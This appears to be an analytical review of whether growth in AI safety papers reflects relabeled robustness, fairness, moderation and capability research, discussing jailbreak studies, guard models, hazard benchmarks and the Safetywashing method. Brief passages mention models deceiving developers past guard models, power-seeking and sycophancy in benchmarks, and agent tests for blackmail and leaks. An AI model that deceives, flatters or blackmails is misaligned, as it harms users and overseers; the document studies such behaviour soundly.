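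The cycle of attack and defense also carried over. Someone publishes a defense, then someone else breaks it with an attack designed for it. Carlini demonstrated this on a defense for image classifiers from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images and appeared to do even better under attack in its inventors' own test. When he changed one character in the test code, accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He also showed that the best defenses on a standard set of images improved steadily up to 2020 and then hardly at all over the next four years.

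In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see the same overconfidence in defenses for language models, pointing out that the original tests exaggerated how well some of them worked. Correction may be slower this time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers broke more than 50 published defenses in the earlier period, but argues that this is unlikely to happen again. Large models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient, so fewer outsiders will have the money or the incentive to check.

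The older literature is also far larger than the new one. Carlini estimated that researchers had written over nine thousand papers on the image problem in ten years. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defenses were written about language models from 2023 to 2025. If these rough figures are right, a small part of the older field could have produced all of the new literature by switching from images to language models.

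### What changed

| | Attacks on image classifiers | Attacks on chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | A wrong label | Content that the developer wants the model to refuse |
| Limits on the attacker | Small changes to a given image | Usually none on the text, and some researchers let the attacker retrain the model |
| How researchers find attacks | Automatic search | Often human ingenuity, which still beats automatic search |
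| Test of success | The label is wrong | Someone, or another model, judges the output harmful |
| Mathematical guarantees | Some, for small changes | None for most defenses |

Researchers had to limit how far an attacker could change an image because the correct answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Attacks on chat models dropped these limits because a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. In symbols, the older attacker needed a small δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label for x, while the newer one looks for any input x such that f(x) belongs to H, the set of harmful outputs.

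Nobody has managed to define H. Carlini asked his audience what function equals 1 whenever a model gives bomb instructions and 0 otherwise, and admitted that he didn't know. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge the output instead. Rando and colleagues list several faults in these judges. One that matters a great deal for relabeling is that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

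If the judge in a jailbreak study checks only for refusal, the problem is close to the older one of attacking image classifiers. The chat model is in effect a classifier with two labels, "refuse" and "comply", and the attacker has made it pick the wrong one. Calling this work "safety" is not far from relabeling. A researcher who instead checks whether the answer would really help someone make a weapon has switched to safety research, because the image work never measured that harm.

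Security researchers have a good reason to study refusals for their own sake. Qi and colleagues respond to the complaint that models give naive and impractical answers about bombs even after a successful attack. They argue that, from a security perspective, a guardrail is a critical property of the system, so its failure matters in itself, and that studying such failures now prepares people for more capable models. But this argument rests on protecting the system, so it would justify the older work on image classifiers nearly as well. It gives little reason to think that robustness work became a different kind of research.

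Some fields kept their name while the problem they study changed. "Unlearning" originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the model ended up as if it had never seen it. Rando and colleagues explain that, for language models, researchers now use the word for removing whole topics, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. A count based on titles would miss this change.

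Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that small changes to images were always a stand-in for real attacks and researchers are finally working on the real thing. If so, the field kept the same purpose when it moved to language models, and its earlier work was preparation. Safety researchers also had a reason to welcome robustness researchers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, says that many people in safety had expected robustness to improve naturally as models became more capable. Yet attackers could still exploit systems that were far better than people at a narrow task, and FAR.AI argued that this weakness would cause many kinds of plans for aligning advanced AI to fail.

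### When a team changes its test model

Silva counts attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research and attacks on language models or agents as safety research, so a team that starts attacking language models or agents instead of vision models can appear as new safety effort. Similarly, methods that protect personal data during training count as ethics, while attacks that extract training data from large language models count as safety.

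The rule uses the type of model tested as a proxy for the harm. That is often reasonable, since an image classifier can't tell anyone how to make a weapon. But an attack on a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative also aims for a wrong label, just as attacks on image classifiers do. Silva's confirmed count includes such a paper only if its abstract makes safety the main goal or one of two equal goals. Two teams could therefore run the same experiment, and only the one whose abstract emphasized safety would be counted.

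Most of the papers in question belong to two of Silva's subfields, red-teaming (422 papers) and adversarial robustness (127), which together make up about a quarter of the narrow count. Papers with the older aim are probably more common in adversarial robustness, since 7% of its abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 22% for red-teaming. This is weak evidence, though, because Silva did not count general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk. A paper on weapons instructions could therefore be counted as mentioning no harm.

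Renamed robustness research could explain at most 44% of the increase in papers from 2020 to 2025. That limit assumes that all 549 papers were old work under a new name and that all of them appeared in 2025. Without them, the 2025 count would fall from 1,282 to 733, which is still about 22 times the 34 papers of 2020. The true share is surely lower, because many of these researchers began studying a new harm as well as a new model.

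### Explainability mostly stayed outside the narrow count

Silva's rule classifies work on explanations more by the kind of insight it offers than by the model tested. General insight into how models work counts as safety, after-the-fact explanations of a narrow or deployed model's decisions count as reliability, and explanations for the people a decision affects count as ethics. A team that switched from showing which pixels led to a diagnosis to showing which words led to it would usually still not count as doing safety research.

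Silva applied her definition of safety research to 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as explainability. Her initial screening placed 44.5% of them in reliability, 19.2% in safety, 18.3% in ethics and 18.0% in general machine learning, so about four in five are not safety research by that definition. Including them makes a broad count such as Roytburg and Miller's larger, but it would create false growth only if the count's scope widened over time.

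Interpretability accounts for 761 papers, or 34.9% of the narrow count. Even if all 66 explainability papers that Silva placed in safety were also interpretability papers, they would make up less than 9% of the 761. This suggests that interpretability is more than the old explainability literature under a new name. It doesn't prove that the other papers were new kinds of work, since Roytburg and Miller's collection lacks some of the 2025 conferences and they may have filed other interpretability papers under safety.

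Some relabeling could still come from research on language. Silva puts linguistic analysis in general machine learning, so a 2020 study of the grammar that a language model had learned could land there. A similar study from 2025 might count as safety if its abstract described the work as insight into how models reason. Stated harms can't separate the two, because only 2% of the interpretability abstracts mention harm to people or groups. It is unknown how many of the 761 papers are like this, and finding out would require reading the older linguistic papers alongside the newer interpretability ones.

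### The change in mix from 2020 to 2025

Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, training and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. The number of interpretability papers still grew, but much more slowly.

There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so the standard 95% intervals for that year's shares are wide: about 39% to 71% for interpretability and about 8% to 34% for the attack and defense group. Both 2025 shares fall outside these ranges, so the shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

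Over the six years, red-teaming and adversarial robustness account for 46% of the 1,206 papers in the group that rose to 60%. Another third is on alignment training, and most of the rest covers safeguards and tests of model behavior, so the rise should not be read as a takeover by robustness researchers. Silva links the growth to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something to train, test and attack.

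Other AI researchers were changing direction at the same time. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that research moved away from basic perception tasks, such as recognizing objects in images, toward safety, agents and models that combine text with other media. A robustness researcher who switched from images to language in 2023 may just have been following this wider trend.

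### Following the researchers themselves

No published study appears to have followed individual robustness researchers across 2023 to measure how many relabeled their work and how many switched fields. Researchers' public statements are suggestive at best. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini gave three reasons for studying the subject: to make models more robust in general, to protect them against the worst possible attack, and to protect them against practical attacks. None of these mentions alignment. In a later talk to alignment researchers, he explained why the two fields face related problems and warned against choosing problems that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. He spoke as an outsider to alignment, not as someone who had changed fields.

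Carlini's publications don't show an abrupt change of topic either. ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists 2023 work by him on attacking and defending classifiers and on what models memorize from their training data. The "adversarial examples" directory on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2025 post about his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, but he could have changed employers without changing research problems.

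Labels are even less reliable. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, tags Carlini's profile with control, scheming and deception, among other topics, but the biography on the same page describes him as a researcher in adversarial machine learning. The tags may describe his whole group of Anthropic mentors, but anyone who used them to count safety researchers would include him without learning what he works on. Biggio's group is now part of a "Joint lab on Safety and Security of AI", though his history of the field calls the subject machine learning security in its title. The lab's name alone doesn't show whether its research changed.

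Studies of other moves between research fields offer parts of a method. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) counts each author's papers by subfield and year, labels authors by where they publish most, and records a move into AI when the label changes between two active years. Such a study would separate researchers who switched fields from new entrants, because people with no earlier papers can't be mistaken for movers. Roytburg and Miller's data can't show when an author switched, because they gave each author a single score for the whole period. Someone who moved from ethics to safety in 2023 looks the same as someone who did both all along.

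The topic labels also have to be narrow enough to show a change. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared language researchers who moved to other venues with those who stayed. With broad labels, both groups seemed to have hardly changed, partly because about 74% of the papers fell under "Artificial Intelligence". With finer labels, the movers had clearly drifted further than those who stayed. Some drift is normal, but *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that authors in five areas of computing generally keep fairly stable topics from one period to the next.

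A study of robustness research could start with everyone who published at least three papers on attacks against image classifiers between 2018 and 2022, and collect all their work up to 2026, including preprints and workshop papers. Readers would see only the methods and results, without titles, introductions or dates. For each paper, they would record which model was attacked, what the attacker wanted and could do, and what counted as success. The study would also need a comparison group of image researchers who had never worked on robustness, to show how much of any shift in research was common to the whole field. Because papers rarely explain why researchers changed direction, the study could also ask them in a short questionnaire.

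The entries under "what counted as success" would be the most informative, because they would separate papers that count any response without a refusal from papers that count only answers that could help someone do serious harm.

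## Did fairness and content moderation work become safety research?

Fairness researchers mostly kept calling their work fairness after 2023, but much content moderation now takes place inside chatbots, where developers call it safety.

### Fairness in the conference papers

Ethics papers did not become scarcer as safety papers multiplied, which suggests that fairness researchers did not move into safety in large numbers. Silva's count of ethics papers grew 3.8-fold between 2020 and 2025, and their share of accepted papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Fairness and discrimination accounted for about 40% of ethics papers over the whole period, which implies very roughly 130 fairness papers in 2020 and 490 in 2025. The conferences grew 2.9-fold in that time, so fairness research grew faster than they did.

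The trend is less steady at the machine learning and language conferences, where ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025 while safety had reached 6.4%. Ethics researchers weren't withdrawing to their own conferences, though, as the share of ethics papers published at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO fell from 40% in 2020 to 2022 to 32% in 2023 to 2025.

These figures are better evidence against switching than against relabeling, because Silva's models sorted papers by main focus. A fairness paper with "safety" added to its title would usually still have counted as ethics.

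The comparison with Roytburg and Miller's collection has the same weakness, but it shows that the two teams drew the boundary between ethics and safety in nearly the same place. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,091 of the matched papers as ethics. Silva's screening put 81.1% of those in ethics, 4.7% (about 98 papers) in safety, 4.5% in reliability and 9.6% in general machine learning. About 181 papers moved the other way, from Roytburg and Miller's safety class to Silva's ethics class. These two groups together make up about 7% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller put in either class.

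Part of this separation comes from Silva's rule that most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics. The rule could keep fairness research out of the safety class even if many fairness researchers had started to call their work safety. Silva acknowledges this and checks her results against the vocabulary of the abstracts.

Only 8.8% of her safety papers use ethics vocabulary, such as "bias" or "fairness", to describe the harm they address. This suggests that little of the safety count is renamed fairness research. But the figure covers only papers that the rule had already classified as safety, so it can't show what fairness researchers call their work.

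A looser upper limit on relabeling counts all 246 safety papers (11.3%) whose abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups. Even if all of them were renamed fairness research and had appeared in 2025, the safety count would still have grown 30-fold instead of 38-fold. This limit might miss some renamed papers that mention no such harm, but 78% of ethics papers do mention one. The share of safety papers mentioning such harm also rose only slightly, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025, while an influx of fairness researchers should have raised it more.

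Ethics and safety papers also use different methods. About 10% of ethics papers include studies of people, compared with 1% of safety papers, and 5% of ethics papers audit a system, compared with 0.4%. Researchers who had only relabeled their ethics work as safety would have kept using these methods.

The best evidence on labels comes from papers about race. Silva used a model to identify 254 papers, from either class, in which race was a central or substantial topic. The abstracts described the racial harm in the vocabulary of ethics in 245 papers, of safety or both in three, and of neither in six. By Silva's approximate count, 79 of the 254 papers study language models or other generative AI, including one from 2020 and 37 from 2025, and 76 of those 79 describe the harm as an ethics problem. These researchers studied the same technology as safety researchers, in the same years, but kept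 their own vocabulary.

Silva gave the model each paper's class along with the abstract, and the class may have influenced its answer. This measure is therefore not fully independent of her classes, although she treats it as if it were. A second model agreed on 96% of the papers, but it had also seen the class. Race is also only one part of fairness research, and papers on gender, age or disability could differ.

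Roytburg and Miller's keyword scores don't depend on Silva's rule and suggest much the same. Only 609 of their 6,442 papers (9.5%) matched phrases from both the safety list and the ethics list, so few researchers were adding safety terms to papers that still used the terms of fairness research. But among researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had matched phrases from both lists across their work. A single ambiguous word can put someone in this group, since "transparency" is on the ethics list and "explainability" is on the safety list. Still, many people seem to work on both subjects and write about them separately.

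### Bias tests on lists of safety tests

Other people have applied the safety label to fairness research that was published under a different name. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. It used a deliberately broad definition of safety, and 33 of the datasets measure social bias. The earliest of these, from 2018, tested for gender bias in software that works out which person a pronoun refers to. The review did not rely on a keyword search, partly because many relevant datasets, including bias tests, may not mention "safety".

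Including bias datasets widens the count, but it doesn't exaggerate growth, because the reviewers applied their definition to every year. Of the 25 datasets published from 2018 to 2021, 14 were about bias, compared with 19 of the 119 published from 2022 to 2024. Without the bias datasets, the totals would be 11 and 100, so growth would look steeper. Including older fairness research raises the starting point, as it does in the broad counts of papers.

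Developers include tests of bias and toxicity in their safety testing. Röttger and colleagues examined the documents for 29 releases of leading language models, as of July 2024, and found that 16 reported some safety testing. Six reported results on BBQ, a 2022 test of social bias in a model's answers to questions, which made it the second most used open safety dataset. Three used ToxiGen and three used RealToxicityPrompts, which both test whether a model completes text in a toxic way. A count of safety evaluations in such documents will therefore include research on bias and toxicity. Eleven of the 16 releases relied at least partly on private tests whose content outsiders could not check, and practice may well have changed since July 2024.

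### From users' posts to models' answers

Before chatbots, content moderation mostly concerned what people posted online. A company wrote rules, people labeled posts that broke them, and engineers trained a classifier to flag similar posts. Companies often called the department in charge "trust and safety", so the word "safety" was already in use for this work.

When a chatbot writes the text, a developer can enforce the same kind of rules in two ways. The first is a guard model, a separate model similar to the old classifier, which reads the user's message or the chatbot's answer and flags anything that breaks a rule. The second is refusal training, which teaches the chatbot itself to recognize and decline harmful requests. With refusal training, the developer changes the system that would have written the bad text instead of removing the text afterward.

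Researchers were calling this work "safety" before the surge in safety papers. Röttger and colleagues point to two groups who introduced datasets for the "safety" of dialogue agents in 2019. The label became more prominent in 2022, when Anthropic released two broad collections of red-teaming conversations and Meta released its own datasets.

Developers have used some content moderation data for safety training. ToxicChat is a set of 10,166 chat entries that researchers built to evaluate systems for moderating conversations. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open language model with 65 billion parameters whose safety training data included ToxicChat. Safety training has also drawn similar criticism to content moderation. A 2025 paper that Silva cites found that alignment training harms racialized users, as earlier papers had found for toxicity classifiers.

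Researchers who worried about catastrophe also did work that resembled content moderation. The 2022 study *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* trained a filter to catch story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers chose this task because it was a manageable way to practice making a system that almost never fails, not because they objected to violent fiction. A moderation researcher could have run much the same experiment for a different reason.

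Under Roytburg and Miller's search terms, content moderation work can easily change category. Their ethics list includes "content moderation" and "hate speech", while their safety list includes "guardrails", "safety filters" and "input/output filtering". Suppose a team published a hate-speech classifier for social media in 2020 and a similar classifier for chatbot answers in 2024. If the first abstract contains "hate speech" and no other listed phrase, the paper counts as pure ethics. If the second contains both "hate speech" and "guardrails", it counts as mixed, but if the team writes "harmful content" instead of "hate speech", it counts as pure safety. Roytburg and Miller's instructions to their language model also favor a safety label for the second paper, since their example of a safety paper is a method that makes language models less likely to generate harmful content.

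In Silva's narrow count, the subfields closest to moderation are safeguards (124 papers) and evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91). Even if all 215 papers were renamed moderation research and had appeared in 2025, excluding them would still leave 31-fold growth in safety papers. Also excluding the 398 papers on alignment training, which covers much more than refusals, would leave about 20-fold growth. Renamed moderation research therefore can't explain most of the growth in the narrow count. It probably matters more in broad counts and in companies' descriptions of their safety work, which include more of the older research.

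### A moderation rulebook as a safety benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that creates standard tests for AI, set up an AI Safety Working Group at the end of 2023. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial version of the test that the group published the next year. The group defined 13 categories of hazard after reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets and the community guidelines of at least ten trust-and-safety departments. The trial version tested seven of the categories.

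| Hazard category | Test prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27,250 | 63% |
| Violent crimes | 5,110 | 12% |
| Non-violent crimes | 2,530 | 6% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 2,290 | 5% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2,050 | 5% |
| Sex-related crimes | 2,050 | 5% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1,810 | 4% |

Social network moderators would recognize most of these categories, and only indiscriminate weapons clearly belongs to catastrophic-risk work. However, the number of prompts exaggerates the weight of hate. Vidgen and colleagues generated the prompts by inserting phrases into templates, and the hate category is so large because they repeated its prompts for many protected groups. A model's overall grade is its lowest grade in any category, so weapons count as much as hate.

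The scoring also resembles moderation. Vidgen and colleagues used LlamaGuard, a guard model built on Meta's Llama 2, to label each response safe or unsafe. They had considered the Perspective API, a widely used content moderation tool, but it performed poorly on some content, was biased across social groups and offered little beyond a single toxicity score. When three people checked 660 responses that LlamaGuard had flagged as unsafe, at least two of them judged that 302 were not unsafe.

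However, the group was now judging what a system helps a person do, which is closer to the concern about weapons. Moderators had applied similar rules to what people said to one another. A typical prompt in the benchmark asks how to run an online scam, and a model fails if its answer gives advice or encouragement. For violent crime, an answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime, but passes if it only describes it. Judging help with scams and weapons is arguably a new problem, even though the rules are inherited. For hate speech, where the text itself does the harm, the change is smaller and "relabeling" fits better.

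The group later dropped "safety" from its name. By version 1.0, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present in *AILuminate*, it was the Risk and Reliability Working Group, and its product was the "AI Risk and Reliability Benchmark". The hazards hardly changed, since the new list of 12 is the earlier list of 13 with elections moved into the category for specialized advice. Version 1.0 tests all 12, and the paper's text still calls the product an AI-safety benchmark. A count based on titles would include the 2024 paper and miss the 2025 one, even though the second describes a more complete version of the same test.

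Hate is one of the 12 hazards, but bias is not. Ghosh and colleagues list bias as an additional hazard under exploratory studies and future work, probably because the benchmark scores a single answer to a single prompt. A judge can often tell from one answer whether it is hateful. Unequal treatment usually shows up only when answers are compared, such as when a model gives different advice to two job applicants whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds. The benchmark could therefore cover moderation more easily than fairness, which would have needed a different kind of test.

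### Two complaints

Ethics researchers have complained that AI safety took over their field and their funding. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, the claim that concern about unlikely but extreme risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that already affect people, especially marginalized groups. Silva makes a strong version of it, citing an interview in which Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. She also reports that most companies' frameworks for managing severe risks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

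Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked who defines the field in the title of their 2023 *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?". Silva cites it among the accounts that date AI safety's institutional rise to 2023.

The paper counts support only part of this complaint. Safety overtook ethics, and ethics lost some of its share at the larger conferences. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, so safety did not replace them. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, but paper counts can't show whether it would have, or where the money went. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fairness was relabeled. If safety drew resources away from fairness research, the two must have remained different kinds of work, as the vocabulary and methods of the papers suggest.

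Someone who uses "safety" in the narrow sense could make the opposite complaint, that moderation diluted the term. A company can report good safety results after testing for insults and bad advice, without checking whether its model could help with a biological weapon. Röttger and colleagues' review of nine popular benchmarks provides some support for this. TrustLLM had the broadest coverage of safety, including bias and harmful instructions, but it did not test knowledge of chemical weapons.

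Content moderation can be defended as safety research because its tools are also useful against larger harms. Refusal training and guard models can block weapon instructions as well as racist jokes, and developers get far more practice blocking the jokes. This argument works for misuse, where the danger lies in what the model tells someone. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a guard model checks whether text breaks a rule, and a model deceiving its developers could write text that breaks none.

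## When is measuring what a model can do safety research?

Measuring what a model can do is safety research when the result could change a decision about safety, such as whether to release the model. A test's subject and name are not enough to tell whether it qualifies. Silva found only 11 conference papers whose primary subject was dangerous-capability evaluation, but companies also run such tests on their own models. Broad counts of safety research, meanwhile, include a lot of ordinary capability testing.

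### Three kinds of test

A general capability benchmark measures how well a model performs useful tasks, or how much it knows and how well it reasons. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Developers want high scores and advertise them.

A dangerous-capability evaluation, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is meant to show whether a model is approaching or has passed a threshold of ability that would make severe harm possible. Ethics and cost often rule out testing the harmful task itself, so evaluators use proxy tasks, and choosing good ones takes a lot of threat modeling. Because evaluators can't test constantly, they set a pass mark far enough below the real threshold that a model is unlikely to cross the threshold between tests.

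A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it could do something else. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives an example for risk aversion, in which a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. A model that takes the $10 may be able to calculate that the 50% chance of $30 is worth $15 on average.

| Kind of test | Example for a model that writes code |
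|---|---|
| General capability | Can it write software that works? |
| Dangerous capability | Can it break into well-protected systems without help? |
| Propensity | Would it break into a system that it had been told to leave alone? |

Dangerous-capability tests are closer in method to general capability tests than to propensity tests because, like general tests, they measure what a model can do at its best. They differ from general tests in having a threshold based on a potential harm. The names don't help much in telling tests apart. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that "evals" in the AI industry can refer to a wide range of both capability and safety tests.

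No single kind of test shows how dangerous a model is. According to *FUSE* (2026), testing only for hazardous knowledge overstates the risk, because a model may know dangerous facts and still refuse to share them. Measuring only the refusal rate understates it, because a model may refuse most requests but give usable instructions when it does answer. Scoring only the harmfulness of the answers isn't enough either, because evaluators can do that only when the model answers.

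### How Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to separate safety tests from capability tests. They worried that if larger models score higher on a safety benchmark anyway, people can easily present capability gains as safety progress. To find such benchmarks, they compared how models ranked on safety and on capability.

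The analysis began with a matrix B that has one row for each of m models and one column for each of b capability benchmarks. The main version covered 26 openly available chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and similar skills. Each column was rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

Next they applied principal component analysis. This method finds a set of weights, one per benchmark, that spreads the models out as widely as possible when the weighted scores are added up. These weights form the first principal component, PC₁, and the weighted sum is the model's capability score:

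capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark scores among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model (half a billion parameters) to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A model's score is meaningful only relative to the other models compared.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with every safety score turned so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, and with no ties, the formula is

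ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Five invented models show how it works.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80% in the notation of Ren and colleagues. The models rank in almost the same order on the safety test as on the capability score. With only five models, though, this correlation is weak evidence. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance would produce one this high about once in 15 tries.

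Ren and colleagues also ranked models by the computing power used to train them, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. Scores on most benchmarks correlated about as strongly with computing power as with general capability, so a developer could often raise a "safety" score just by using more of it in training.

### What counts as a high correlation

For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

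Comparing the 67.5% figure with the safety results is slightly unfair, because it measures how well one benchmark correlates with another, while the safety results measure how well one benchmark correlates with a score built from twelve. A combined score is less noisy, so correlations with it tend to be higher. The capability benchmarks' correlations with the capability score average about 83%, partly because the score is built from them.

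The choice matters for the first results. MT-Bench, in which language models grade a chatbot's answers to 80 multi-turn questions, had a 78.7% correlation with the capability score. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Ren and colleagues call both correlations high, even for capability tests. Against the 83% average, MT-Bench still looks much like a capability benchmark, while Chatbot Arena is below every capability benchmark except MATH (61.5%). Both are well above the 40% line, which is unsurprising because people prefer chatbots that give correct answers.

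### Results by area

| Area | Tests that track capability | Tests that do not, or that get worse with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ with clear context 76.8% | BBQ with ambiguous context −37.3%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | |
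| Scalable oversight | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% | |
| Calibration (compared with accuracy) | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
| Attacks on language models | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Jailbreaks −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Attacks on image models | ImageNet-A 97.9% | Small hostile pixel changes −41.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | | Biology −87.5%, chemistry −81.1%, cyber −86.0% |

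"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" estimates that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely track models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. Benchmarks within the same area often differ in this respect, so it is hard to say that a whole field is or isn't relabeled capability work.

In ETHICS, models judge everyday moral situations, and more capable models score higher because they know better what people think is right. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test instead measure behavior, such as whether a model seeks power in a text adventure or whether a chatbot repeats the answer its user seems to want. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both ETHICS and the study comparing these benchmarks, so rivalry can't explain why ETHICS did poorly as a measure of safety.

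Most bias tests were distinct from capability, but an important exception is the unambiguous half of BBQ, where the passage that comes with each question contains the answer, so a model mainly needs to read well. In the ambiguous half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may answer with a stereotype. BBQ includes the unambiguous half as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers reported it as a safety result.

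In the case of calibration, the mathematics explains the result. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. If c is the confidence that a model states and p is the share of those answers that are right, the Brier score, for which lower is better, splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score has two parts, and only the first measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time but always states 85% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. The first scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Across models, the Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error leaves out the second part, and its correlation with accuracy is only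 20.1%.

Robustness tests built from typos, paraphrases and trick sentences, most of them optimized against models from several years earlier, now largely measure general ability. A researcher who runs one on a current model and calls it safety is close to relabeling a capability test. But robustness to small pixel changes, the classic attack on image classifiers, does not track accuracy, and neither does robustness to jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues see these two attacks as direct counterparts, which supports the view that some older robustness research was studying something separate from general ability.

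Resistance to plainly worded harmful requests had a −65.5% correlation with capability among base models, which developers have not yet trained to converse or refuse, and a −18.2% correlation among chat models. This is probably because more capable models give more harmful help by default, and developers' training, including refusal training, weakens that link.

The method seems harshest on scalable oversight, the largest subfield in the middle tier of Silva's count. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, are effectively capability benchmarks, and concluded that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers. That may be true of some methods, but an oversight experiment can use GPQA to test whether a person or a weaker model can get true answers from a stronger one. The stronger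 model's own GPQA score doesn't show whether the oversight method works. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers can avoid the problem by holding the model fixed, but that norms of this kind have been weak and people drift away from them.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The 2024 results cover Llama 2, Llama 3, the Qwen 1.5 series and other models of that period, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. No published study appears to have repeated the whole calculation on models released in 2026. Two studies did something fairly similar with newer models and different methods.

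Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. They compared the rankings on every pair of benchmarks, rather than calculating a single capability score, to see whether tests of the same concept were more closely related than tests of different concepts. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same concept, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The broad pattern held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

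Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report no other bias benchmark for recent commercial models, so a release document may present reasoning ability as fairness.

Refusal was the clearest exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, and general capability explained neither tendency. Refusal tests may look distinct from capability partly because a language model grades them. Benchmarks graded that way resembled one another more than benchmarks about the same concept did.

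Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, meaning that the models used tools to carry out tasks. They combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into a measure of capability. It correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and at only +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, some of them newer, for a total of about 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16 and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks moved to +0.34. The uncertainty is large enough that neither change is firmly established.

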